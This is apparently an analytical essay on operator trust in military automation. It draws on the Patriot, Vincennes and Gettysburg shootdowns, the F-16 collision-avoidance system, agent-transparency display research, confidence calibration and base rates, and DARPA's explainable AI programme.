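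Training had reinforced that culture. The board of inquiry criticised it for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and Hawley adds that units certified crews on how well they performed the routines. Crews who did well thought they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions at battery and battalion level, and moved operators on before they became expert. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully autonomous one, even if the rules require human control.

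These findings come from an investigation after the event, with no comparison group. The crews that shot down nine ballistic missiles had much the same training and probably the same trust in the system, but no board examined their thinking. Hawley also had an interest in the conclusion, since he had warned the Army against automatic mode for years. But his warning is also the best answer to the objection that the findings are hindsight. In 1992 he wrote a working paper on automation in air defence, which became the basis of the 2005 primer, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley himself claims only that psychologists can predict the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how often.

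The problems also outlasted the war. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software intended to correct many of the faults, but simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still far too common. The test crews had not trained properly, so the test was a poor measure of the software alone, but the result suggests that fixing the software was not enough.

### From misuse to disuse

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that permission, so in Hawley's judgement the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

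A headquarters imposed this disuse. The crews' own trust in Patriot may not have changed, since they no longer had a decision to make. The order covered both ballistic missiles and aircraft, although Patriot had a good record against missiles and a terrible one with aircraft, so in Lee and See's terms the Air Force's trust lacked specificity.

The decision is easier to defend than it first looks, however. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track, so an order that restricted only engagements of aircraft would not have saved it. The right policy depended on how many missiles Iraq had left to fire. Silencing Patriot could have led to far more deaths than the two shootdowns if there were many, but if there were none, it protected every friendly pilot in range and did no harm. The Air Force could not have known how many were left, and the fact that the decision turned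 out to do no harm does not show that it was sound. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

### The Navy's practice and the USS Vincennes

Aegis does for warships roughly what Patriot does for ground forces. It tracks objects by radar, helps identify them and can fire missiles without further human action. Kahn and colleagues consider the two systems very similar in function, but think the Army tends to favour the system's decisions while the Navy tends to favour those of its sailors.

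Some of the difference between Aegis and Patriot is in the settings. An Aegis crew can separately activate automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks such as weather. Another setting picks out threats for the crew to engage manually, and another lets the system fire on its own at targets that meet set criteria. These settings seem to offer more of Hawley's leverage points than Patriot did, though he does not make the comparison. The Navy also assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is running automatically. A Patriot engagement depended on two people in a van. After 2003 the Army tried to narrow that gap with a new coordination centre similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser.

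In 1988 the crew in one of those centres, aboard the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

They present this as a case of bias against automation, the reverse of Patriot, but their own description doesn't quite support that. A crew that distrusted Aegis would have seen its reading and rejected it, but this crew, they write, did not seem to recognise the information at all. The crew were wrong about the aircraft, but nothing in this account shows that they were wrong about Aegis. The result resembles disuse because the crew failed to use correct information from Aegis. Teaching them that the system was reliable, however, might not have changed the result.

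The crew's circumstances explain a good deal about their error. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*. The crew would have expected an attack and known the danger of reacting too late. Their report that the aircraft was descending was still wrong, but these circumstances make a purely technical explanation seem inadequate.

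The evidence for a sceptical Navy culture is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual that warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty, but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The same passage told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they received no correct IFF response. Sailors who knew their equipment might be faulty could therefore follow the manual and still fire at a friendly contact.

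### The USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* describes the ship's version of Aegis as one of the most modern in service, with much better sensors and networking than the *Vincennes* had.

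The Navy released its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. Press accounts of the full document also cite the equipment faults.

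*Gettysburg* was the group's air defence commander, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The ship took no part in planning that day's strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, and one outage that evening lasted about three hours, according to Marine Corps Times. The IFF system was also failing intermittently. Among other faults, it showed old data and did not match its returns to the ship's other tracks.

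The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagement, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Observers on *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

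The crew kept relying on their degraded equipment. Investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was down. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a finding that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This was misuse, and close to an error of omission, because the equipment didn't mark the jets as friendly and the crew took the missing mark as evidence that they weren't.

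A hypothetical example shows how much that belief matters. Suppose that of 1,000 tracks approaching a ship, 800 are friendly aircraft and 200 are missiles, and that a working IFF system gets a response from 98% of the friendly aircraft. Then 16 aircraft and all 200 missiles are silent, so a silent track is a missile about 93% of the time. If the system is faulty and misses half of the friendly aircraft, 400 aircraft and 200 missiles are silent, and a silent track is a missile only a third of the time. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault will overestimate the chance that a silent track is a missile, even if their reasoning is sound.

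Several watchstanders told investigators that the ship's IFF problems were frequent, so people aboard knew that the system was unreliable. But the sailors on duty did not know its current state, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. A course on how IFF works would not have told them which faults were present that day.

Much of the blame belongs to the equipment faults. A working IFF system would have identified the Super Hornets, and Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. But investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's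 *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

That conclusion relies partly on hindsight. The information was spread across several ships and aircraft, and investigators had time to assemble it, knowing which tracks were jets. The captain also faced a real threat from cruise missiles, and the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The finding about weak challenge is harder to attribute to hindsight, because it concerns how people used information they already had. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had launched both missiles within about a minute, so most of that delay made no difference to either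 jet. However, the ship was tracking a third Super Hornet and could have fired on it.

The role of fatigue is uncertain. Investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors", which could include tiredness, stress or other things, may have reduced the watchstanders' understanding of the situation. They were more definite about another accident on the same deployment, in which a jet was lost when an arresting cable failed. They found that fatigue had led sailors to cut corners on maintenance.

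### What carries over to systems that learn

The mode error would have happened in the same way if a neural network had produced the false track, because it came from an order whose effect depended on a setting the director had overlooked. A fault known to one watch but not the next would also cause the same problem in a system that used a neural network. Operators may find it harder to stay vigilant as systems improve, because they see fewer errors and have less reason to keep looking for them.

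These repairs apply less well to trained classifiers. The Navy could trace its IFF problem to software and pay contractors to correct it, but if a classifier confuses aircraft with missiles, its developers have no equivalent line of code to change. They can retrain it, though that may change its other errors too. Hawley noted in 2007 that Patriot's developers were already looking to more artificial intelligence to fix misclassification. That might have reduced errors, but crews would still have needed to know when the remaining ones were likely.

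These shootdowns also cannot show how often a wrong mental model leads to disaster. Investigators studied them because they ended badly, and crews who held the same false beliefs when nothing went wrong left no record. The time available differs too. The soldier watching drone video may have minutes to ask another unit about a vehicle, so a correct understanding of the software could help far more than it could have helped the Patriot crew, who had less than ten seconds.

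## What the display should tell the operator

The sailors on watch aboard *Gettysburg* did not know that their IFF system was down, while the crew of the *Vincennes* missed correct information that Aegis was already showing them. An extra warning on the screen might have helped the sailors on *Gettysburg*, but it would have added to the information the *Vincennes* crew could miss. Designers need to know which decisions the operator will face so they can choose what to add to the display and what to leave out.

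### Starting from the decision

Endsley, who defined the three parts of situation awareness, also devised a method for this called goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview experienced operators about what they are trying to achieve, break each goal into decisions, and ask what the operator must perceive, understand and predict to make each one. The data that the sensors happen to produce come into it only afterwards. For the soldier with the drone feed, part of the result might look like this:

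| Decision | What the soldier must know | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search an area with no boxes | Which areas the software has covered, and whether the video lags | Before the camera moves on |
| Whether to believe "hostile" | Whether the software can judge whose vehicle it is, or only what type it is | Before reporting it |
| Whether to ask another unit | Where friendly vehicles should be, and how long a reply takes | While a reply can still arrive in time |
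| Whether to do nothing | Whether the software will pass the label on by itself | Before it does so |

The last column affects which countdown the display should show. Suppose the vehicle will reach the checkpoint in four minutes and a neighbouring unit takes 90 seconds to answer. The soldier then has two and a half minutes in which asking is still useful. Counting down to the end of that period, rather than to the vehicle's arrival, would spare the soldier from doing the subtraction under stress.

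Tharrett, Pittaluga and colleagues (2020) write in *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report on equipment for special operations troops, that the aim is to get the right information to the right person at the right time. They warn that if developers focus on the technology and neglect how operators will use it in combat, they risk overloading the operators and wasting money.

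One weakness of the method is that experts describe their current job, which the new system will change. Operators who have only searched video by eye can't say what they'll need once software does the searching. Designers therefore have to repeat the exercise with a mock-up. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, in *Human system integration in future AI-supported MUM-T mission management*, describe this sequence for a fighter pilot's display: study how pilots manage missions, identify the likely human-factors problems, build a mock-up with the users in mind, and have users evaluate it. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI lists avoiding costly rework as a reason to do such testing during development.

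Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, summarises feedback the US Army received from soldiers at exercises and demonstrations between December 2023 and September 2024, including free-text answers from 88 of them about autonomous weapons. They most often asked for equipment that was simple and reliable and didn't slow the unit down. They also wanted it to show its status and have a kill switch, and they wanted control over lethality, provided the control wasn't burdensome. Many were sceptical of voice commands because battlefields are noisy and chaotic, and they did not want sensory overload.

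These requests conflict because a weapon that shows its status and lets the operator control each use of force will have a busier screen than one that does neither. Designers can settle the conflict by using task analysis to identify status indicators that don't bear on any decision, which they can then remove.

### When correct information is no help

Information that bears on a decision can still be poor. It should be objective, which includes being accurate, reasonably complete, and presented with its true source and age. It should also be useful, meaning relevant to the decision, timely, and at the right level of detail. Finally, it should be interpretable, so that the operator can read it quickly and understand it as the designer intended.

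A checkpoint scanner might draw a box around every object in a bag and correctly label each one, such as a comb, wallet, keys, charger or knife. But the guard only needs to decide whether to open the bag, and has to read 30 labels to find the one that matters. By the end of a shift, the guard will probably be skimming them.

Labelling only dangerous objects would remedy this, but a blank screen could then mean either that the bag is safe or that a laptop blocked the view of half of it. The guard will naturally assume the bag is safe. The scanner should therefore leave the comb unlabelled but shade any part of the bag it could not see. The drone software should likewise shade any woodland it has not searched, because an empty stretch looks the same on the screen whether the software searched it and found nothing or never searched it.

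### The transparency model

The best-known account of what a display should reveal about an automated system is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It covers "agents", meaning robots and software that pursue goals with some independence. It defines transparency as how well the interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Its model has three levels, matched to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

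To see what each level adds, suppose one operator supervises three drones, and planning software proposes sending Drone 2 to photograph a bridge. Most of the graphics described below come from examples that Chen and colleagues collected.

**Level 1: current state, goal and plan.** A dashed line on the map runs from Drone 2 to the bridge and turns solid when the operator approves the plan. Beside it are the drone's fuel, speed and current task. The operator can see what the software proposes, but not why Drone 1, which is closer to the bridge, is staying where it is.

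**Level 2** adds the software's reasoning and constraints. A larger icon means a drone can arrive sooner, and a more solid one means it suits the job better. Drone 1's icon is large but faint, because the software has no record of a thermal camera on it. A shaded no-fly zone explains a bend in the proposed route. An operator who knows that the ground crew fitted Drone 1 with a thermal camera this morning can now see that the software is using old information.

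At **Level 3**, the display shows the projected outcome, including an arrival time. A row of blocks represents Drone 2's fuel, and any blocks the trip would use below the refuelling line turn red. The band around the route widens where the only weather report is several hours old. The operator might now notice that the trip would leave Drone 2 unable to escort a convoy later in the day.

The operator doesn't always need all of this. Chen and colleagues point out that in an emergency the proposed action and its likely result may be enough, so a display can leave out the reasoning. Their model differs in this way from Endsley's, in which each level of awareness builds on the one before.

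The display must also not mislead the operator when the software loses contact with the drone. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a red X marks where communication failed, and separate lines show where the drone was going, where its program will have sent it since, and where it will go once contact returns. Without those distinctions, an operator could easily mistake the last known position for the current one.

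The display should show the system's mode as part of its current state, but naming the mode may not be enough. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the order to ready the launchers caused a missile to fire because the batteries were in automatic mode. The word "AUTOMATIC" on a screen would have helped only someone who worked out what "ready" would do in that mode. A display could instead show, next to the control, that readying the launcher will immediately fire at the track.

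Chen and colleagues think a good display should make operators trust an unreliable system less, so they do not expect transparency in itself to increase trust. They judge a display by how operators respond to good and bad advice, using the terms of signal detection theory. Accepting correct advice is a hit and overriding it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection if the operator's own alternative is right. Replacing a bad plan with another bad plan is a separate error. The drone operator who notices that Drone 2 is low on fuel but sends Drone 3 into a thunderstorm makes this error despite understanding the software well enough.

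### What the experiments found

The experiment people cite most in favour of the model is in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants played the operator of a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which included successively more of the model's levels. In three of the eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report, so someone who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

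Performance, trust and ratings of usability rose as the display showed more information. Workload and decision time did not increase.

The agent's mistakes were probably easier to catch because participants had the missing facts in front of them. A display that listed what the agent had considered would let them see what it had left out. If the agent had misjudged a vehicle's speed, the display would have shown the wrong speed as clearly as a right one, and participants would have had nothing to check it against. The result is good evidence that operators can add what they know to a plan when they can see its assumptions, but weaker evidence that they can catch errors in the agent's perception, as a soldier using recognition software must.

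Helldin and colleagues (2014) ran an experiment closer to that soldier's job, in which people identified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research using the model, reports that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty increased both trust and correct classifications. In this experiment, though, the extra information also slowed participants down and increased their workload. A few extra seconds would matter far more to a Patriot crew than to the soldier with the drone feed.

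The same review describes a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched the surroundings for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display, and each used four versions of the display. The first showed the robot's state and goal, the second added the main reason for its current action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty. The researchers tested participants' understanding by asking what the robot was doing and what it would do next.

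Participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display gave its predictions as well as its reasons. They were also better at predicting its behaviour and trusted it more. The effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust. Predictions did more than reasons to help people understand the reasoning, which is a little odd. Perhaps "saving time" means little as a motive until the operator can see how much time the robot expects to save. Showing uncertainty brought no further gain, and reported workload did not differ between the displays.

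These results deserve some caution. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, reported an earlier Army experiment with the squad robot that found no significant effect on situation awareness or workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) does describe a similar levelling off in trust, across two studies, once a display showed uncertainty. But much of this work comes from the programme that devised the model, and the studies share designs and possibly data, so they are not independent confirmation.

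Research on another Army agent, RoboLeader, shows that extra information can make people more willing to accept bad advice. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles, watched for threats and answered messages from their command, while RoboLeader suggested changes of route. About a third of its suggestions were wrong. Julia Wright and colleagues gave one group only the suggestions, a second group the reasons too, and a third group more detail about the reasons. Participants who saw the reasons accepted fewer bad suggestions than those who saw none. Those who also saw the additional detail performed worse and accepted more bad suggestions than those who saw only the reasons.

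This may be because the participants had other things to do. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) tested the effect of competing tasks directly. Their participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, using advice that was sometimes wrong. When this was their only task, a more transparent display helped them tell good advice from bad. When they had to do other tasks at the same time, the more transparent display made them trust the advice more, decide faster and lean towards agreeing with it.

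A busy operator may not have time to read an explanation, and may take its presence as a sign that the advice is sound. If so, measuring only speed and trust would badly mislead a designer, because in that experiment both improved while the display was encouraging people to agree with the advice.

### Workload

Military drone operators will mostly be busy. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (Chan, 2017) cites an estimate that one person can manage about four or five uncrewed vehicles with a good deal of automation, and armed forces would like that number to be higher. Each added vehicle gives the operator another set of states, reasons and forecasts to follow.

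Chen and colleagues expected more information to mean more work for the operator, who has to read it. Several of their suggestions would move that work to the computer. The software can calculate and show whether fuel will last, so the operator doesn't have to compare two figures. It can also use the size or solidity of an icon in place of a number. They advise against relying only on menus that open when the operator points at a vehicle and vanish afterwards, because the operator must then remember one vehicle's figures while looking up the next.

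The experiments that found no increase in workload are inconclusive. People may report the same workload because they ignored the extra information, and a small increase is easy to miss in a study with few participants. Designers also can't learn much about the sixth hour of a night shift from a half-hour laboratory session. It would be more useful to compare operators using the new display with operators using the old one while both do the whole job, including the interruptions.

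The display can reduce the load by showing different things at different times. Before a mission, the drone operator could study the planner's assumptions at leisure. During the mission, the screen might show only the plan, its likely outcome and anything that has changed. This requires the operator to have absorbed the assumptions beforehand and the software to recognise which changes matter.

### Collision avoidance on the F-16

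The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is one of the most automated safety systems in military service, but it shows its operator very little. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls it up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It has to act without permission because the pilots it protects are often disoriented or have blacked out under high acceleration.

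Before the system acts, two chevrons appear on the pilot's head-up display and move toward each other. The recovery begins when they meet. The chevrons show the pilot what the system is about to do and roughly how soon, so a conscious pilot can choose to pull up first. They don't show the reason for the recovery, since the pilot already knows why the aircraft should not fly into the ground.

The engineers put most of their effort into deciding when the system should act. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, and would soon switch off a system that took control whenever they did so. The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because the system can't prevent any if pilots have switched it off. The engineers therefore delayed the recovery until after a competent pilot would have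 pulled up. As a result, the system will fail to prevent some collisions that an earlier recovery would have prevented.

Pilots seem to have accepted this trade-off. Joseph Lyons and colleagues studied the system's test pilots and found that their trust depended on unwanted recoveries being rare, on the manoeuvre being similar to the one they would have flown themselves, and on demonstrations that the system worked. Nhut Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service and found that most of them trusted it. Stories of real rescues helped, as did understanding how the system behaved. Such interviews show that pilots liked the system, but they are weaker evidence about whether anyone flew more carelessly because of it.

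The F-16 system has advantages that most military AI lacks. It avoids terrain, which stays close to its mapped position and isn't disguised as something else. It has one task and performs one manoeuvre. A pilot who wakes up climbing away from a mountain knows that the system worked, while the soldier who reports a vehicle may never learn whose it was. Two chevrons give the pilot enough information because the engineers made the system's behaviour easy to predict.

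### What a display cannot fix

The F-16 case supports the main objection to this work on displays, which is that no screen can make an unpredictable system understandable. Chen and colleagues' levels suit software that chooses a plan to meet a goal within constraints, because there is something to display at each level. A recogniser that labels a truck "hostile" has no plan, and its calculation involves millions of numbers, none of which means "forest" or "captured vehicle". A designer can still fill the space for reasons with a clear, plausible explanation, but it would mislead the operator about how the recogniser produced the label.

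Even a perfectly honest display cannot warn the soldier about a weakness that the developers have not found.

The armed forces could answer this objection by choosing and building the system for predictability before designing its screen. They could choose, from two recognisers of similar accuracy, the one whose errors follow a rule that an operator can remember. They could have the software switch off automatically outside the terrain and weather in which it has been tested. They could also give it a narrower job, such as finding vehicles while people decide whose they are. Each option has a drawback. A recogniser that only finds vehicles leaves the soldier with more work, and one that shuts down in snow is useless to a unit in the mountains in winter. More regular errors are also easier to exploit, because an enemy who learns that the software misses vehicles under netting will cover its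 vehicles with netting.

Predictability alone isn't enough either, since Patriot's engineers could have said exactly what the launcher order would do.

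## Showing reliability, uncertainty and reasons

Suppose the label on the soldier's drone feed now reads "hostile, 90%". The number is a confidence score that the software computes for each vehicle. Some designs also give a reason, for example by highlighting the part of the image that most influenced the label. Designers hope this information will let the soldier tell reliable labels from unreliable ones. Whether this works depends on what the number refers to and whether the soldier can check the reason.

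### What a confidence score means

A classifier's raw score ranks the categories on its list, and nothing in the arithmetic makes a score of 90% mean a 90% chance of being right. A score is calibrated when it matches how often the software is correct. For every value *p*,

P(label is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

so that out of 100 vehicles labelled with a score of 90%, about 90 have the right label. If only 70 do, the software is overconfident, and a soldier who takes the number at face value will be overconfident too.

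Neural networks often produce poorly calibrated confidence scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used isotonic regression to correct this problem in a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The method compares raw scores with how often the model was right on examples it did not train on, then fits a curve that never falls and converts raw scores into corrected ones. A raw score of 95% might become 80%, but a review with a higher raw score than another never gets a lower corrected score.

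To be useful, a calibrated score also has to separate correct labels from wrong ones. If the hypothetical recogniser from the earlier sections showed its overall accuracy, 84.5%, beside every vehicle, the score would be perfectly calibrated across the whole mix of open ground and forest, but the soldier would learn nothing about any particular vehicle. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the model was right about 42 of 50 reviews. It made one error among the 25 reviews with the highest scores and seven among the other 25. Someone with time to read only half the reviews properly could use the scores to pick the half with most of the errors.

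Calibration also holds only in conditions like those where it was measured. If the unit moves entirely into forest, where the recogniser is right 60% of the time, the printed 84.5% is nearly 25 percentage points too high, even though the software has not changed.

A single score can also hide several kinds of doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four difficulties in combining evidence about an object from several sources. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object nearby, the sources may conflict, or the object may be missing from the list of possibilities. A score of 60% could result from any of these, and a soldier would want to respond to each differently. Waiting for a sharper image helps if the evidence is imprecise, but not if the object is a combine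 harvester and the software can only choose between types of tank.

### When targets are rare

Parasuraman and Riley's warning about neglected base rates applies to confidence scores as well as to alarms. Take 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile, and a detector that flags 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the rest:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
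| **Not flagged** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%, although the detector has classified 95% of the objects correctly. (A detector that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

The same calculation is easier to do in odds. Before the flag, the odds that an object is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely on a hostile object as on a harmless one, since 90% is 18 times 5%, so it multiplies the odds by 18. That gives 18 to 49. The flag always multiplies the odds by the same amount, and what it ends up meaning depends on where they started:

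| Share of objects that are hostile | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 3% |

The table also shows how a calibrated score can become wrong in the field. Developers often test a detector on a set with plenty of targets, because a realistic set would contain too few to learn from. If half of the objects in the test set are hostile, 95% is the correct confidence for a flag. If a unit then uses the detector where one object in fifty is hostile, the screen still shows "95%" beside each flag, but only about a quarter of the flags are right. To correct this, somebody has to estimate how common hostile objects are in that area and enter the estimate into the software. Intelligence staff are better placed to do that than the detector's developers.

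Suppose the soldier should act only when a flag is at least 80% likely to be right, as in the earlier example. If 2% of objects are hostile, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 220 without the detector missing any more targets. Adding a second check may be easier. If another sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, an object that both flag is hostile 87% of the time, although both will flag only 16 of the 20 hostile objects. A second camera that fails in the same shadows as the first would help much less.

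### How false alarms lead to disuse

A soldier who spends two minutes checking each of the 67 flags will need more than two hours, including over an hour and a half on harmless objects. Skipping some would be natural. But if the soldier checks only a random quarter of the flags, he or she will find about a fifth of the hostile objects, even though the detector flags 90% of them.

A soldier who doubts each flag and keeps checking is using the detector well, because it has narrowed the search from 1,000 objects to 67 and missed only two hostile ones. Ignoring the flags completely is disuse, and an operator who decides that the detector is "bad" loses the benefit of the narrower search. By Lee and See's idea of specificity, the soldier should trust the detector to narrow the search but distrust it as grounds for shooting.

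A high false alarm rate can also make people worse at the task. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a 2021 experiment in which participants searched for mines in an underwater simulation, with and without an automated target recogniser. The researchers set the recogniser to raise either few false alarms or many, without changing its ability to tell mines from other objects. When it raised many, participants were worse at telling mines from other objects, and less confident, than they were without it.

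### Telling people how reliable an aid is

If operators misjudge an aid's reliability, the obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable it is. Researchers have tried this with aids for identifying soldiers, often with students as participants.

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies at Cameron University. Students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing a reason increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve it.

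Explaining why a system makes errors can lead people to excuse them. Someone who is told that shadows sometimes look like a person may blame every mistake on shadows without asking how many slides have them. The explanation would help much more if it included a number, such as the error rate on slides with heavy shadow, or if participants could use it to spot the doubtful slides themselves.

An earlier experiment with the same kind of slides, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, suggests that the students didn't simply reject imperfect aids. It had 91 participants, 226 slides and an aid that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of accuracy, with average rates of 27% and 13%. People who can't find a camouflaged soldier may well follow an aid they don't much trust.

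Misuse can have the higher rate and still cause fewer errors than disuse. Suppose that the 27% applies to the slides on which the aid was wrong and the 13% to those on which it was right, and that neither rate changed with the aid's reliability. With the 90% aid, misuse would then cause about 6 errors over the 226 slides and disuse about 26, because the aid was seldom wrong. With the 60% aid, misuse would cause about 24 errors and disuse about 18. A trainer who knew only the two percentages would warn every group about misuse, when users of the 90% aid would need a warning about disuse instead.

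Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested an aid closer to real equipment, a simulated rifle-mounted device that queries a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If the transponder replies, the device reports "friend", and otherwise it reports "unknown". As with the silent tracks that *Gettysburg*'s crew saw, "unknown" could mean an enemy or a friend whose transponder had failed. Depending on the condition, 67% or 80% of the "unknown" targets were hostile, and the researchers told only some participants which figure applied.

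The difference between those figures could reasonably change a decision to fire. If shooting a friend loses three times what shooting an enemy gains, firing is justified only when the target is more than 75% likely to be an enemy. Without other evidence, only an "unknown" from the better aid would meet that threshold. Participants who knew the figure adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience.

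A reliability figure given in a briefing goes out of date when conditions change, and a soldier under fire may not remember it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore put the aid's current reliability on the display. They compared several formats and found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the information appeared together with the target than when it appeared elsewhere on the screen. The soldier is already looking at the target, and would have to look away to read a number in a corner and then connect it with the right object.

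The mine detection experiment had broadly similar results. Participants who knew that the recogniser's false alarm rate had changed remained about as ready to report a mine, while the recogniser's setting seemed to influence those who did not know. The informed group also trusted the recogniser more, although its performance was the same for both groups. Some of that trust may have been gratitude for the information, which would be of little help to a designer in predicting how people would use the recogniser.

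Feedback about the operators themselves has worked less well. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), telling participants how well their trust was calibrated did not help them use the advice more accurately, and it did not add to the benefit of a more transparent display. Knowing that they trust a system too much on average does little to help operators decide whether its next recommendation is wrong.

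Few of these experiments used serving soldiers. In one, Army researchers gave 22 military operators of uncrewed aircraft a simulated target identification system of either high or low reliability. Reliability affected the operators' trust less than the researchers had expected, and its effects seemed to depend on how tired the operators were. With only 22 people, this is tentative evidence at best, but a half-hour experiment with rested students could not have shown whether fatigue mattered.

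### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The figures in these experiments describe an aid's average performance, whereas an explanation gives a reason for one particular output. The largest attempt to make such explanations useful was the Explainable AI programme, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* web page, the research teams worked on two kinds of problem. In the first, a classifier helped an intelligence analyst sort data. In the second, an autonomous system learned by trial and error to carry out simulated missions.

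*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a program in which most teams built learning systems that were easier to explain, along with interfaces to present the explanations. A separate team drew on the psychology of explanation to devise ways of measuring whether the explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. An explanation can easily improve understanding and trust without improving performance.

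The programme's user studies involved about 12,700 people, about 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave decisions alone. Explanations helped performance mainly when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could cancel the gain. In some driving experiments, letting users also advise the system in words raised their trust more than explanations alone did.

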